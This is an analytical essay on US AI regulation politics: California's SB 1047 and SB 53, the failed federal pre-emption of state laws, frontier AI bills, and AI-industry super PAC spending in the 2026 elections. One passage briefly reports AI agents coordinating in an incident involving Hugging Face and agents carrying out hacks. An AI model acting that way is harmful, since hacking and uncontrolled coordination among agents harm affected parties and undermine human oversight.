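The bill's sponsors, by contrast, announced on the day of the veto that SB 1047 had brought AI safety to the "forefront of a national movement" (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). One of them, Economic Security California Action, also called the veto the loss of the country's "most promising opportunity" for guardrails (*Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support*, 2024). The sponsors had an obvious interest in describing a defeat as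 progress, but Newsom himself wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about AI's threats. Opponents of the bill also expected more legislation. The state Chamber of Commerce thanked the governor and predicted work on new standards the following year (CalChamber, 2024).

Encode and Economic Security California Action returned as sponsors of SB 53, which Newsom called a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York passed its similar RAISE Act, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Midha had warned that "this will be a national battle" if SB 1047 passed, but the battle became national even though the bill failed.

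The campaign probably helped make the bill famous, but a first-of-its-kind proposal backed by Hinton and Musk would have drawn attention without a16z. AI also kept improving, which gave legislators in other states their own reasons to act. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, California would have had a binding duty of reasonable care, which SB 53 does not contain. The state's rules are therefore both later and weaker than they would have been, so in California at least, the campaign did not backfire.

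It could still have backfired elsewhere, if the publicity encouraged legislators in New York or Illinois. But supporters of the later laws give another reason for them. Beauclarine Thomas, who handles state and local government relations for Anthropic, called the Illinois law "the strongest AI safety bill" in GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026). She said the choice was "state action versus no action", rather than state versus federal action.

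## The campaign to override US state AI laws

In May 2025, while SB 53 was still before California's legislature, Republicans in the US House of Representatives proposed to stop all states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried to override state AI laws through a defense bill, an executive order and several drafts of a national framework. By early December 2026, Congress had neither overridden them nor passed a frontier AI law of its own.

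### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put the moratorium in the budget bill that contained Trump's tax plans. The moratorium would have blocked states and localities from enforcing laws written specifically for AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, according to *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye. Tene wrote in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* that it would have stopped more than 1,000 AI bills then moving through state legislatures. The proposal contained no federal rules to replace them.

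The moratorium was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also pushed for it. *US Senate removes controversial 'AI moratorium' from budget bill* (Bellan, 2025) lists Sam Altman and Marc Andreessen among the moratorium's Silicon Valley supporters, who said it would prevent an unworkable patchwork of state laws.

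Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress in May to oppose the AI moratorium, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. The attorneys general of Colorado, Tennessee, New Hampshire and Vermont, two Democrats and two Republicans, led the effort. Some Senate Republicans thought their own states had valuable AI laws, and others disliked a provision that put popular internet grants at risk, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

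Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who championed the moratorium in the Senate, tried to save it by making a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. They agreed on a five-year pause for states that wanted a share of $500 million in federal AI infrastructure money, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, saying it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, offered the amendment that removed the moratorium on July 1.

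The Senate was less united than its vote to remove the moratorium suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis, who was about to retire, voted to keep it. Once the deal had collapsed, senators who might have accepted a five-year pause had nothing to gain by voting to keep the moratorium. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so four of them could have defeated the moratorium by joining all the Democrats. The outcome therefore depended on a handful of Republicans, and Cruz had come fairly close to winning over enough of them.

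### An alliance with little else in common

The opponents of pre-emption wanted very different things. Attorneys general wanted to keep enforcing consumer protection laws, such as those against robocalls and deepfakes. Child-safety groups wanted states to restrict chatbots for minors. Unions worried about jobs, and AI safety groups valued state laws on frontier models because Congress had passed none. Religious and social conservatives also worried about children, and many already distrusted large technology companies.

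These groups would have struggled to write an AI law together, but they only had to agree that states should remain free to pass one. The moratorium's breadth made this easier because it threatened nearly all state AI laws, including those each group cared about. A ban on one kind of law would have angered only the people who cared about that law.

This is better evidence of provoked opposition than anything that followed Andreessen's manifesto. The attorneys general wrote in response to an amendment that threatened their powers, and they had allies in the Senate. Meyer and Staggenborg expect a countermovement under those conditions. But most of these organizations already existed, and they were defending laws and powers against a bill. There is little sign that enthusiastic talk about AI would have brought them together by itself.

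### The defense bill and the executive order

House Republicans considered a second attempt in November 2025, this time in the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. On November 18 Trump wrote that "overregulation by the States" was threatening economic growth and called for "one Federal Standard" (JURIST, *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*, 2025). A week later, 36 attorneys general urged congressional leaders to reject the idea (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025). More than 270 state lawmakers also objected, and this attempt also failed.

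Trump turned to an executive order in December, telling Sacks and the director of the White House science office to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress, according to *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026). He also directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, an idea from a draft that had circulated in November. The campaign could now attack state laws one at a time, but overriding them all still required Congress to pass a law.

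### What the Institute for Family Studies found

Toscano and Stone work for the Institute for Family Studies (IFS), a conservative think tank that promotes marriage and family life. The institute has repeatedly warned against pre-emption, so it had an interest in finding that voters disliked the idea. It polled voters on the subject three times in 2025, then ran a larger survey.

| IFS survey | Sample | What respondents preferred |
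|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1,000 | Opposed the moratorium by 3 to 1 |
| September 2025 | 2,000 | By 9 to 1, wanted Congress to put child safety measures ahead of laws to advance the AI industry, such as pre-emption |
| November 2025 | 1,000 | Rejected pre-emption in the defense bill by 3 to 1 |
| Published January 2026 | Almost 6,200, nationally and in six states | 62% said states should be free to regulate AI use in businesses and at home |

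The ratios leave out undecided people, so a margin of 3 to 1 could mean 75 percent against 25, or 45 percent against 15 with the rest unsure. The September question is the least useful because respondents had to choose between children's safety and an industry's interests. Someone who favored both a national AI standard and strong protections for children would probably have chosen children's safety.

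The January report also contains an experiment, which gives better evidence about elections. Toscano and Stone told each respondent about one imaginary candidate for Congress with a randomly chosen party and position. The candidate supported making AI companies liable for harms to children, "laws limiting state AI regulation", or faster permits for power plants serving data centers. Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. The candidate's score is the percentage who said more likely minus the percentage who said less likely.

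Liability for harms to children was popular with both parties. Supporting pre-emption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump had done best in 2024, even among Republican-leaning voters, but not in other states. Toscano and Stone conclude that Republicans from safe states take a serious risk by supporting pre-emption, because they often worry most about a primary challenge from the right.

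That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The researchers divided the country into three groups of states after noticing that Republicans in their six chosen states differed from Republicans elsewhere, and patterns found this way are more likely to be accidental. They also admit that people are poor judges of what would change their vote. The experiment's wording, "laws limiting state AI regulation", mentions only what voters would lose. It did not test an offer of national rules in exchange, which a candidate in a real campaign would make.

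The report overstates its case when it claims that "absolutely no pro-AI positions" help elected officials, because it later says that Republicans in blue states favor Republican candidates who support pre-emption.

### Doug Fiefia

In Utah, one of the six states in the survey, Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia had introduced a bill requiring transparency from AI companies. In early 2026 the White House pressed him to drop it, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. He publicly refused and ran for the state Senate, criticizing AI investors' political spending. He won his primary in June and promised to continue working on AI.

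His victory shows that a Republican could defy Trump's White House over AI and still win a primary in a very Republican state. It is unclear whether the dispute helped him, because no poll measured his support before and after the White House intervened. He may have won because of his record, his opponent or local issues. Still, other state legislators could see that White House pressure had not ended his career, which made it less frightening to them.

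### The argument for a single standard

The case for national rules is stronger than the failure of the moratorium suggests. A developer usually trains one model and offers it in all fifty states. If California and New York require different tests, the developer has to run both, and a ban in one large state could affect what people in other states can use. A company with a large legal department can handle these differences more easily than a new competitor. Texans could also be affected by rules written by California legislators they cannot vote for.

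The federal government is also better equipped for the most dangerous problems. It has classified intelligence, secure computers, and experts in cyberattacks and in biological and nuclear weapons, as OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out. It can also negotiate with other countries. A state agency judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon would lack most of these resources.

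The moratorium's leading opponents accepted much of this case for a federal law, but they objected to removing the states' rules before writing national ones. After the 99–1 vote, Cantwell said the result would let senators work on "a new federal framework", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Blackburn said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed its own protections for children and privacy, and she later released a large federal AI bill.

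A harder question is whether national rules should be a minimum or a maximum. If they are a minimum, states can add stricter rules, so companies would still face different requirements in different states. A maximum would give companies uniform rules, but if Congress set weak ones, states couldn't strengthen them.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a compromise on June 4, 2026. Their 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The freeze was less than a third as long as the moratorium and covered far fewer laws. It would have left states more room to regulate how people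 use AI, which might have satisfied some of the child-safety groups.

The draft did not satisfy enough of the alliance. Unions and consumer advocates opposed it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. An AI safety group said it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Safety groups had a particular reason to object, because the laws they had fought for, such as SB 53, were laws on development. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by mid-September 11 AI bills had passed House committees, but none had reached the floor.

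### Leicht's warning to accelerationists

In the spring of 2026 the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Failing the Future* that the accelerationists' strategy was gaining them time but would lead to worse laws later. He conceded that they had fought demands for regulation "to a draw", but thought the draw would not last.

His main argument is that the accelerationists' opponents will write the eventual law, because people who insist that no rules are necessary cannot also offer a detailed proposal for good ones. When a disaster or an alarming poll persuades politicians to act, they will use whatever drafts are available.

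Leicht adds that a lack of rules makes a disaster more likely, because the least careful companies can release dangerous products, and the whole industry shares the blame. Voters can easily see the harm a chatbot does but find it much harder to tell when AI deserves credit for a cheaper drug or a better job. He predicts that moderate politicians will then enter the 2028 primaries with nothing to show worried voters, while populists in both parties promise to stop AI. He therefore wanted accelerationists to help pass a fairly broad law in 2027, with outside oversight of developers and support for workers.

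Leicht expected some accelerationists to answer that they still had time to win with a national framework and more election spending. Others might point to Vice President JD Vance, the likely Republican nominee, who would struggle to distance himself from the administration's record. Leicht replied that Vance could change his message, and that there was little domestic AI policy to tie him to. The industry's language has since moved toward Leicht's position. After the June primaries, Josh Vlasto, co-founder of the industry super PAC Leading the Future, said it would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", Axios reported. Leicht had warned that such language could be a "fig leaf" for continued obstruction.

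A better reply to Leicht is that delay can benefit companies even if the later law is strict. Uber's 2015 deal in New York gave it three years to grow before the city limited it. AI companies that avoid federal rules until 2028 or 2029 will have trained several more generations of models by then. Leicht's argument depends on the eventual law being strict enough to outweigh the benefit of those years, and nobody can know yet whether it will be.

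One event in October supports his view that a modest early law could serve the industry better than none. Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and feared that it would prevent stronger regulation later. If Hashim is right, accelerationists who block modest laws are giving up protection against stronger ones.

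### Trump and the White House Accord

Trump's position became harder to predict as AI incidents accumulated. By early August 2026, OpenAI was explaining how its AI agents had coordinated during an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reporters were learning of more hacks by agents. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met leading companies that week and produced a voluntary framework.

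On September 29 Trump promised at a public event that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and rejected calls for guardrails. Later that day he announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed what he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company promised "robust internal controls", internal reviews, an "independent external auditor" to check that the controls worked, and a board committee to study the auditors' reports.

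Trump called the accord "morally binding", while House Speaker Mike Johnson called its commitments voluntary (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies were already doing some of what they promised. Trump had rejected guardrails a few hours before he signed the accord, yet its text said that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

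He continued to alternate between accepting and opposing regulation. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. His officials, meanwhile, made the accord more demanding. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

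### Three bills that leave state laws alone

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

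| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Party | Democrat | Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before a model's release | Models must meet government safety standards |

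The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. The center could therefore ban fully automated AI research.

None of these proposals is law. Until January 2029 a bill will need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers, so Democratic control of Congress will not be enough to enact one. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if Trump signed it in July 2027, companies would not have to follow most of its rules until January 2029.

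### The campaign, the hacks and the election

The attorneys general organized in May 2025 and the Senate voted that July, long before the AI agent hacks or the 2026 election. The obvious cause of their opposition is therefore the attempt to override the states.

This explanation is much less convincing for the strict federal proposals of late 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, after the hacks, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would still have overridden state AI laws. So the hacks probably increased demand for federal safety rules but did not end demand for pre-emption.

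The three proposals without pre-emption came together after Democrats won control of Congress in November. Most of their sponsors are Democrats, whose party had resisted pre-emption all along, which explains some of the change. But in June Trahan had accepted a three-year freeze on state laws as part of a bargain with Obernolte. Her revised bill omits the freeze, and Obernolte has not formally joined it, although the two are still talking. With her party about to run the House, she had less reason to give him the freeze.

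## The 2026 US elections: super PACs for and against AI rules

In August 2025, the month after the Senate removed the moratorium, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC network with roughly $100 million. They wanted a Congress that would replace state AI laws with a single national standard. A rival network, Public First, formed within months and also got much of its money from the AI industry. The two networks spent more than $21 million on one Democratic primary in Manhattan. The candidate Leading the Future opposed lost, but the winner also supported AI regulation. In November 2026, most of the Republicans either network had backed in close races lost.

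The attack in Manhattan provoked a large response from donors. There is much less evidence that it changed how people voted, although many observers called these results a backlash.

### The two networks

Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept. The network has one arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. It copied the method of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network.

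Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First, which also has an arm for each party. It wants states to keep their AI laws unless Congress passes adequate safeguards. Its best-known donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, the network's central nonprofit. Anthropic's donations had reached $40 million by August, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026).

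Anthropic gave money to Public First Action on the condition that none of it be spent on elections, as Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the network's super PAC. Public First Action also sent nearly $10 million to the network's Democratic arm in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Carson says the group had raised $30 million from other organizations before Anthropic's first gift, so it could have sent that sum without using Anthropic's money. But if Anthropic pays for a group's lobbying and public education, the group can spend more of its other donations on elections.

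Part of the opposition to Leading the Future is therefore a rival AI company with its own commercial interests. Carson objects to this description, and told the Associated Press that "two philosophical movements" were fighting, each with wealthy supporters. His view has some merit, since employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to Public First's super PAC, even though OpenAI's president was financing the other side. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC that two Democratic operatives founded in June 2026, has also received donations from current and former OpenAI employees and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

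Figures for "AI industry money" can combine money from both sides of this division. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, including gifts from both Anthropic and its opponents. By late June, groups that wanted stricter rules had spent more on the elections than groups that wanted lighter ones, nearly $28 million against $22 million, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026).

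It is also unclear who provoked whom. Public First's founders created it explicitly to counter Leading the Future, which makes it a countermovement in Meyer and Staggenborg's sense. But Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argued to Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. He doubted that "any of this would have happened" without that support. Kovacevich's group had opposed SB 53, so he may be inclined to blame the law's supporters. The timing fits his account, though, because the fight over California's bills began well before either network existed.

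### The RAISE Act and Alex Bores

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires major AI companies to publish information about their safeguards and report safety incidents. The safeguards concern "catastrophic" risks that could injure more than 50 people, such as AI engineering a new virus. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the State Assembly and a former computer engineer, sponsored the act. Leading the Future opposed his original bill but accepted a modified version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025.

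Two months earlier, Bores had entered the primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, which covers much of Manhattan. In November, Leading the Future pledged to keep him out of the House as payback for the bill, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. It also promised to "aggressively oppose" politicians elsewhere who it thought were playing games with American leadership in AI.

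The district was a strange choice because it is among the most Democratic in the country, and several of the network's main donors were prominent supporters of Trump. Bores's strongest rival, Assembly member Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so defeating Bores was unlikely to give the industry a friendlier representative, but it could frighten other politicians. Molly White told NPR before the vote that she expected one junior member of Congress to have little effect on AI law, and whichever side won to use the result as a threat.

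In an early advertisement aimed at Manhattan Democrats, Leading the Future made the industry's argument for pre-emption. It said laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR story republished by Michigan Public.

After Anthropic's allies began spending on Bores's behalf, Leading the Future accused him of having been bought by a company. His opponents repeated the charge. One of them, Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, told Bores he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic" (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Bores answered that the choice was between regulating the powerful and leaving them alone, and that teachers, technology workers and activists also supported him.

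### How much the primary cost

Estimates of the spending range from about $21 million to $27 million, mainly because some cover only the two big networks.

| Estimate | Against Bores | For Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge, two networks | — | — | $21.3 million |
| Stan, two networks | More than $8.1 million | About $15 million | About $23 million |
| Politico, all AI super PACs | $8 million | More than $18 million | More than $26 million |
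| Rogelberg, all AI super PACs | $8 million | $19 million | $27 million |

Jenkins reports that Public First's Democratic arm spent $13 million supporting Bores. Adding the $8.1 million spent against him gives $21.1 million, very close to Sledge's total. The other $6 million or so for Bores came from outside the two networks, including from You Can Push Back, a super PAC founded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor. Guardrails Alliance added $285,000.

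Stan's $15 million is the hardest figure to explain, since Politico puts Public First's share at roughly $12 million and Jenkins puts it at $13 million. Stan's figure may include some money from other groups. The best estimate of what AI super PACs spent on the race is $27 million, about $21 million of it from the two networks.

### What the attack did for Bores

AI super PACs spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him. At least some of this support was a direct reaction to the campaign against him. Brown and colleagues report that Larsen said he had joined the race because of OpenAI's "threats to make examples of candidates" in favor of regulation. This is unusually good evidence of backlash because Larsen himself named the campaign as his reason for joining the opposition. However, it shows a backlash among donors rather than typical voters,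 since Larsen is a billionaire with a stake in Anthropic.

The attack also brought Bores national attention. Reporters across the country covered him as an underdog fighting technology money, and NPR found that the many advertisements, mailers and texts seemed mainly to have raised his profile in a crowded field. The day before the vote, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that he had gained support because of the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored California's bills, went further, telling Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that "the backlash" had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning.

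Calvin's comparison can't show how many voters were reacting to the attack, because the result combines several effects. A little-known candidate in a five-person race usually gains support once people have heard of him, and Bores also had $19 million of supportive advertising. If the attack prompted most of that spending, it helped him indirectly even if no voter resented it. Some voters may also have believed the attacks, which would have reduced his support.

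Lasher won on June 23 with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came a close second. Leading the Future probably deserves little credit for this, since Lasher was the expected winner and was backed by $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and in his victory speech he told both AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

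Leading the Future's election-night statement did not name Bores, and a person familiar with the group's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another such campaign against anyone else. A week before the vote, Carson had told the Associated Press that "we win either way" because Lasher was also good on AI. Afterward, he called Bores's loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it had shown how much money AI safety advocates could raise. Kovacevich was unimpressed, telling Politico that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed."

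Dean Ball, who had helped write one of the polls on SB 1047, also criticized the attack, even though he was a skeptic of AI regulation. He had advised the Trump White House and was about to join OpenAI. Leading the Future had spent $8 million to help elect Lasher, but Ball thought it wasn't crazy to argue that the network should have supported Bores. On that argument, Bores was better for the industry because Lasher wanted a moratorium on data centers and Bores did not.

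Bores thought his race had moved AI from "a minor or latent issue" to the forefront of politics. He also thought AI motivates both donors and voters because it affects nearly everyone, whereas cryptocurrency affects fewer people. He was probably right about donors. But in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI ranked only 29th in importance among 39 issues, although it had risen faster than any other.

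Earlier in the campaign, Bores had warned that the spending would deter legislators from regulating AI. There is little sign that it did. Matt Sledge reported in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that candidates in the fall tried to present themselves as more in favor of AI safety and regulation than their opponents. This evidence is incomplete, because a legislator who quietly abandons a bill out of fear leaves no record for a reporter to find.

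### Advertisements that left out AI

Leading the Future's early advertisement against Bores was unusual in making an argument about state laws. By August, the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, had cataloged more than 175 advertisements by AI super PACs in federal and state races. Its researchers said most of them did not discuss AI as a campaign issue. The Associated Press reported that advertisements by AI and cryptocurrency groups in the March Illinois primaries only occasionally alluded to their industries and focused instead on opposing President Trump.

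One exception was an advertisement from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group that supported Roger Marshall, a Republican senator from Kansas. The advertisement promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". Marshall lost, but the groups spent only $81,000 promoting AI in that race, so the advertisement probably had little effect.

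If an advertisement doesn't mention AI, viewers can react against its backers' position on AI only if someone tells them who paid for it. Opponents therefore tried to make the money an issue, as Bores did in Manhattan. Data for Progress, polling for Guardrails Alliance, asked more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio about candidates supported by AI super PACs. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew of such backing. Guardrails Alliance wanted this result, and people tend to overstate how much a single fact would change their vote. The result also applies only to voters who know about the money, and many did not.

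According to an analysis by The Intercept, Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which paid for advertising production, airtime and consultants. Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission in May that this hid the firms doing the work. The network said its methods were legal. The commission could not act because it had too few members to vote.

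### Winning the easy races

By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, two had not yet had their elections, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois had lost, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The network was already citing a string of wins in April, and after the June primaries its spokesman told Axios that it would keep building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". Public First did equally well, winning everywhere except in Manhattan.

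Both networks mostly supported candidates who were already likely to win. In most races, AI super PACs backed incumbents, who usually beat their challengers. Both networks also supported Byron Donalds, the Republican frontrunner for governor of Florida. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to help him, while Public First praised his apparent opposition to federal pre-emption. Because the two networks have opposite aims, his victory can't show which of them voters preferred.

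The networks became even more cautious in the general election. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but as of October 26 they had spent $8.5 million on general election races, $7.4 million of it from Leading the Future. Only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future was involved in one seriously contested race, in South Carolina, where it was supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham.

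Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate influence, thought the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Public First instead told The Intercept that its rival's "biggest backers are walking away". Both critics had reasons to describe the retreat as a humiliation, but the timing of primaries could also explain much of it. In a safe district the primary decides who goes to Congress, so a group that prefers safe districts will spend most of its money early. Leading the Future was following that plan in April, two months before Bores lost, when it pledged $1.5 million to three candidates in reliably Republican districts, according to Fox News.

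That explanation does not account for the unspent money. The network had $34 million on hand in its last report before the election, when control of Congress was undecided, and finished with just over $20 million. A group confident in its advertisements would probably have spent more in close races, unless it was saving the money to frighten the next Congress.

Some of the industry's leaders had also lost enthusiasm. Brockman cancelled a second donation to Leading the Future, and in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. OpenAI had started to support stricter state measures and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models. Carson attributed the company's growing distance from Leading the Future to pressure from his own network. That pressure may partly explain the change, but the White House's growing interest in regulating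 frontier models since November 2025 gave OpenAI another reason to change its position.

### The general election

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Graham, the candidate Leading the Future spent the most to support in the general election, lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the network's spending on Graham at $4.8 million, while White counts nearly $4.1 million in AI money through the runoff and general election. Public First called election night "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts" and claimed to have won 10 of its 17 races.

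White's list of competitive races shows how the candidates fared according to who was paying.

| Race | AI super PAC spending | Source of the money | Republican's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Leading the Future | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
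| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Public First | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary; $612,000 against her in the general election | Leading the Future; Guardrails Alliance | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Public First | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in the primary | Public First | Won |

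Party seems to have mattered much more in these seven races than either side's position on AI. Republicans lost six of them. Two of the losers had support from Leading the Future, two from Alliance for a Better Future and one from Public First, and Public First attacked the sixth. Marques lost in a district that Republicans had redrawn in their party's favor, even though the network that wants more regulation had spent nearly a million dollars to help him win his primary. His loss suggests that voters were not punishing opponents of AI regulation.

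### Backlash or landslide

Democrats won control of Congress that night, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger about data centers helped them do it. That may be right, and voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But people who dislike a data center near their home are reacting to the building, and would probably dislike it even if Leading the Future did not exist. Chow's argument is about the technology's effects on voters and leaves open whether the industry's political campaign made the backlash worse.

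One could test that by comparing Republicans who had AI super PACs behind them with similar Republicans who didn't. Citation Needed's *Elections*, White's database of races with AI money, lists three Republicans who lost with no recorded AI super PAC spending in their races: Zach Nunn in Iowa, Mike Lawler in New York and Michael Whatley in North Carolina. All three received direct donations from AI companies or executives, but these were too small to attract much attention. Nunn's total was the largest, at $146,751. The Cook Political Report rated Lawler's race a toss-up and the other two as leaning toward or likely for the Democrat.

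So Republicans in close races were losing whether or not AI super PACs were involved. Three cases are too few to rule out a modest effect. A better comparison would use margins of victory, adjusted for how each district normally votes, because a candidate could have lost a few points to AI money in a race that the national swing had already decided.

Andrews made data centers part of her message and won in South Carolina, where Democrats rarely win, but hers was one of several victories that would have been surprising in an ordinary year. Democrats also won Senate races the same night in Texas and in Kansas, where AI groups had spent very little. Montana's 1st District had counted as reliably Republican in April, yet its race was still too close to call the day after the election.

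Wealthy donors and candidates with no connection to the AI dispute also did badly. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's preferred candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. Greg Abbott had a $106 million campaign fund, but Democrats still won the governorship of Texas. Anyone who argues that AI money caused Republican defeats would have to explain why so much other money failed at the same time.

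Leading the Future's primary wins are no better evidence of what voters wanted, since most of them, like Fairshake's, came in easy races. The wins could still be useful to the network. Sledge thinks the aim may have been to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members who can stop a bill may be as valuable as members who can pass one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block them.

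However, blocking bills would give Leading the Future only part of what it wants. If Congress passes nothing, companies avoid new federal rules, but the RAISE Act, SB 53 and other state laws stay in force. To replace them with a national standard, the network's allies would need 60 votes in the Senate, and many of the Democrats they would have to persuade have opposed pre-emption since 2025.

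## Local opposition to data centers

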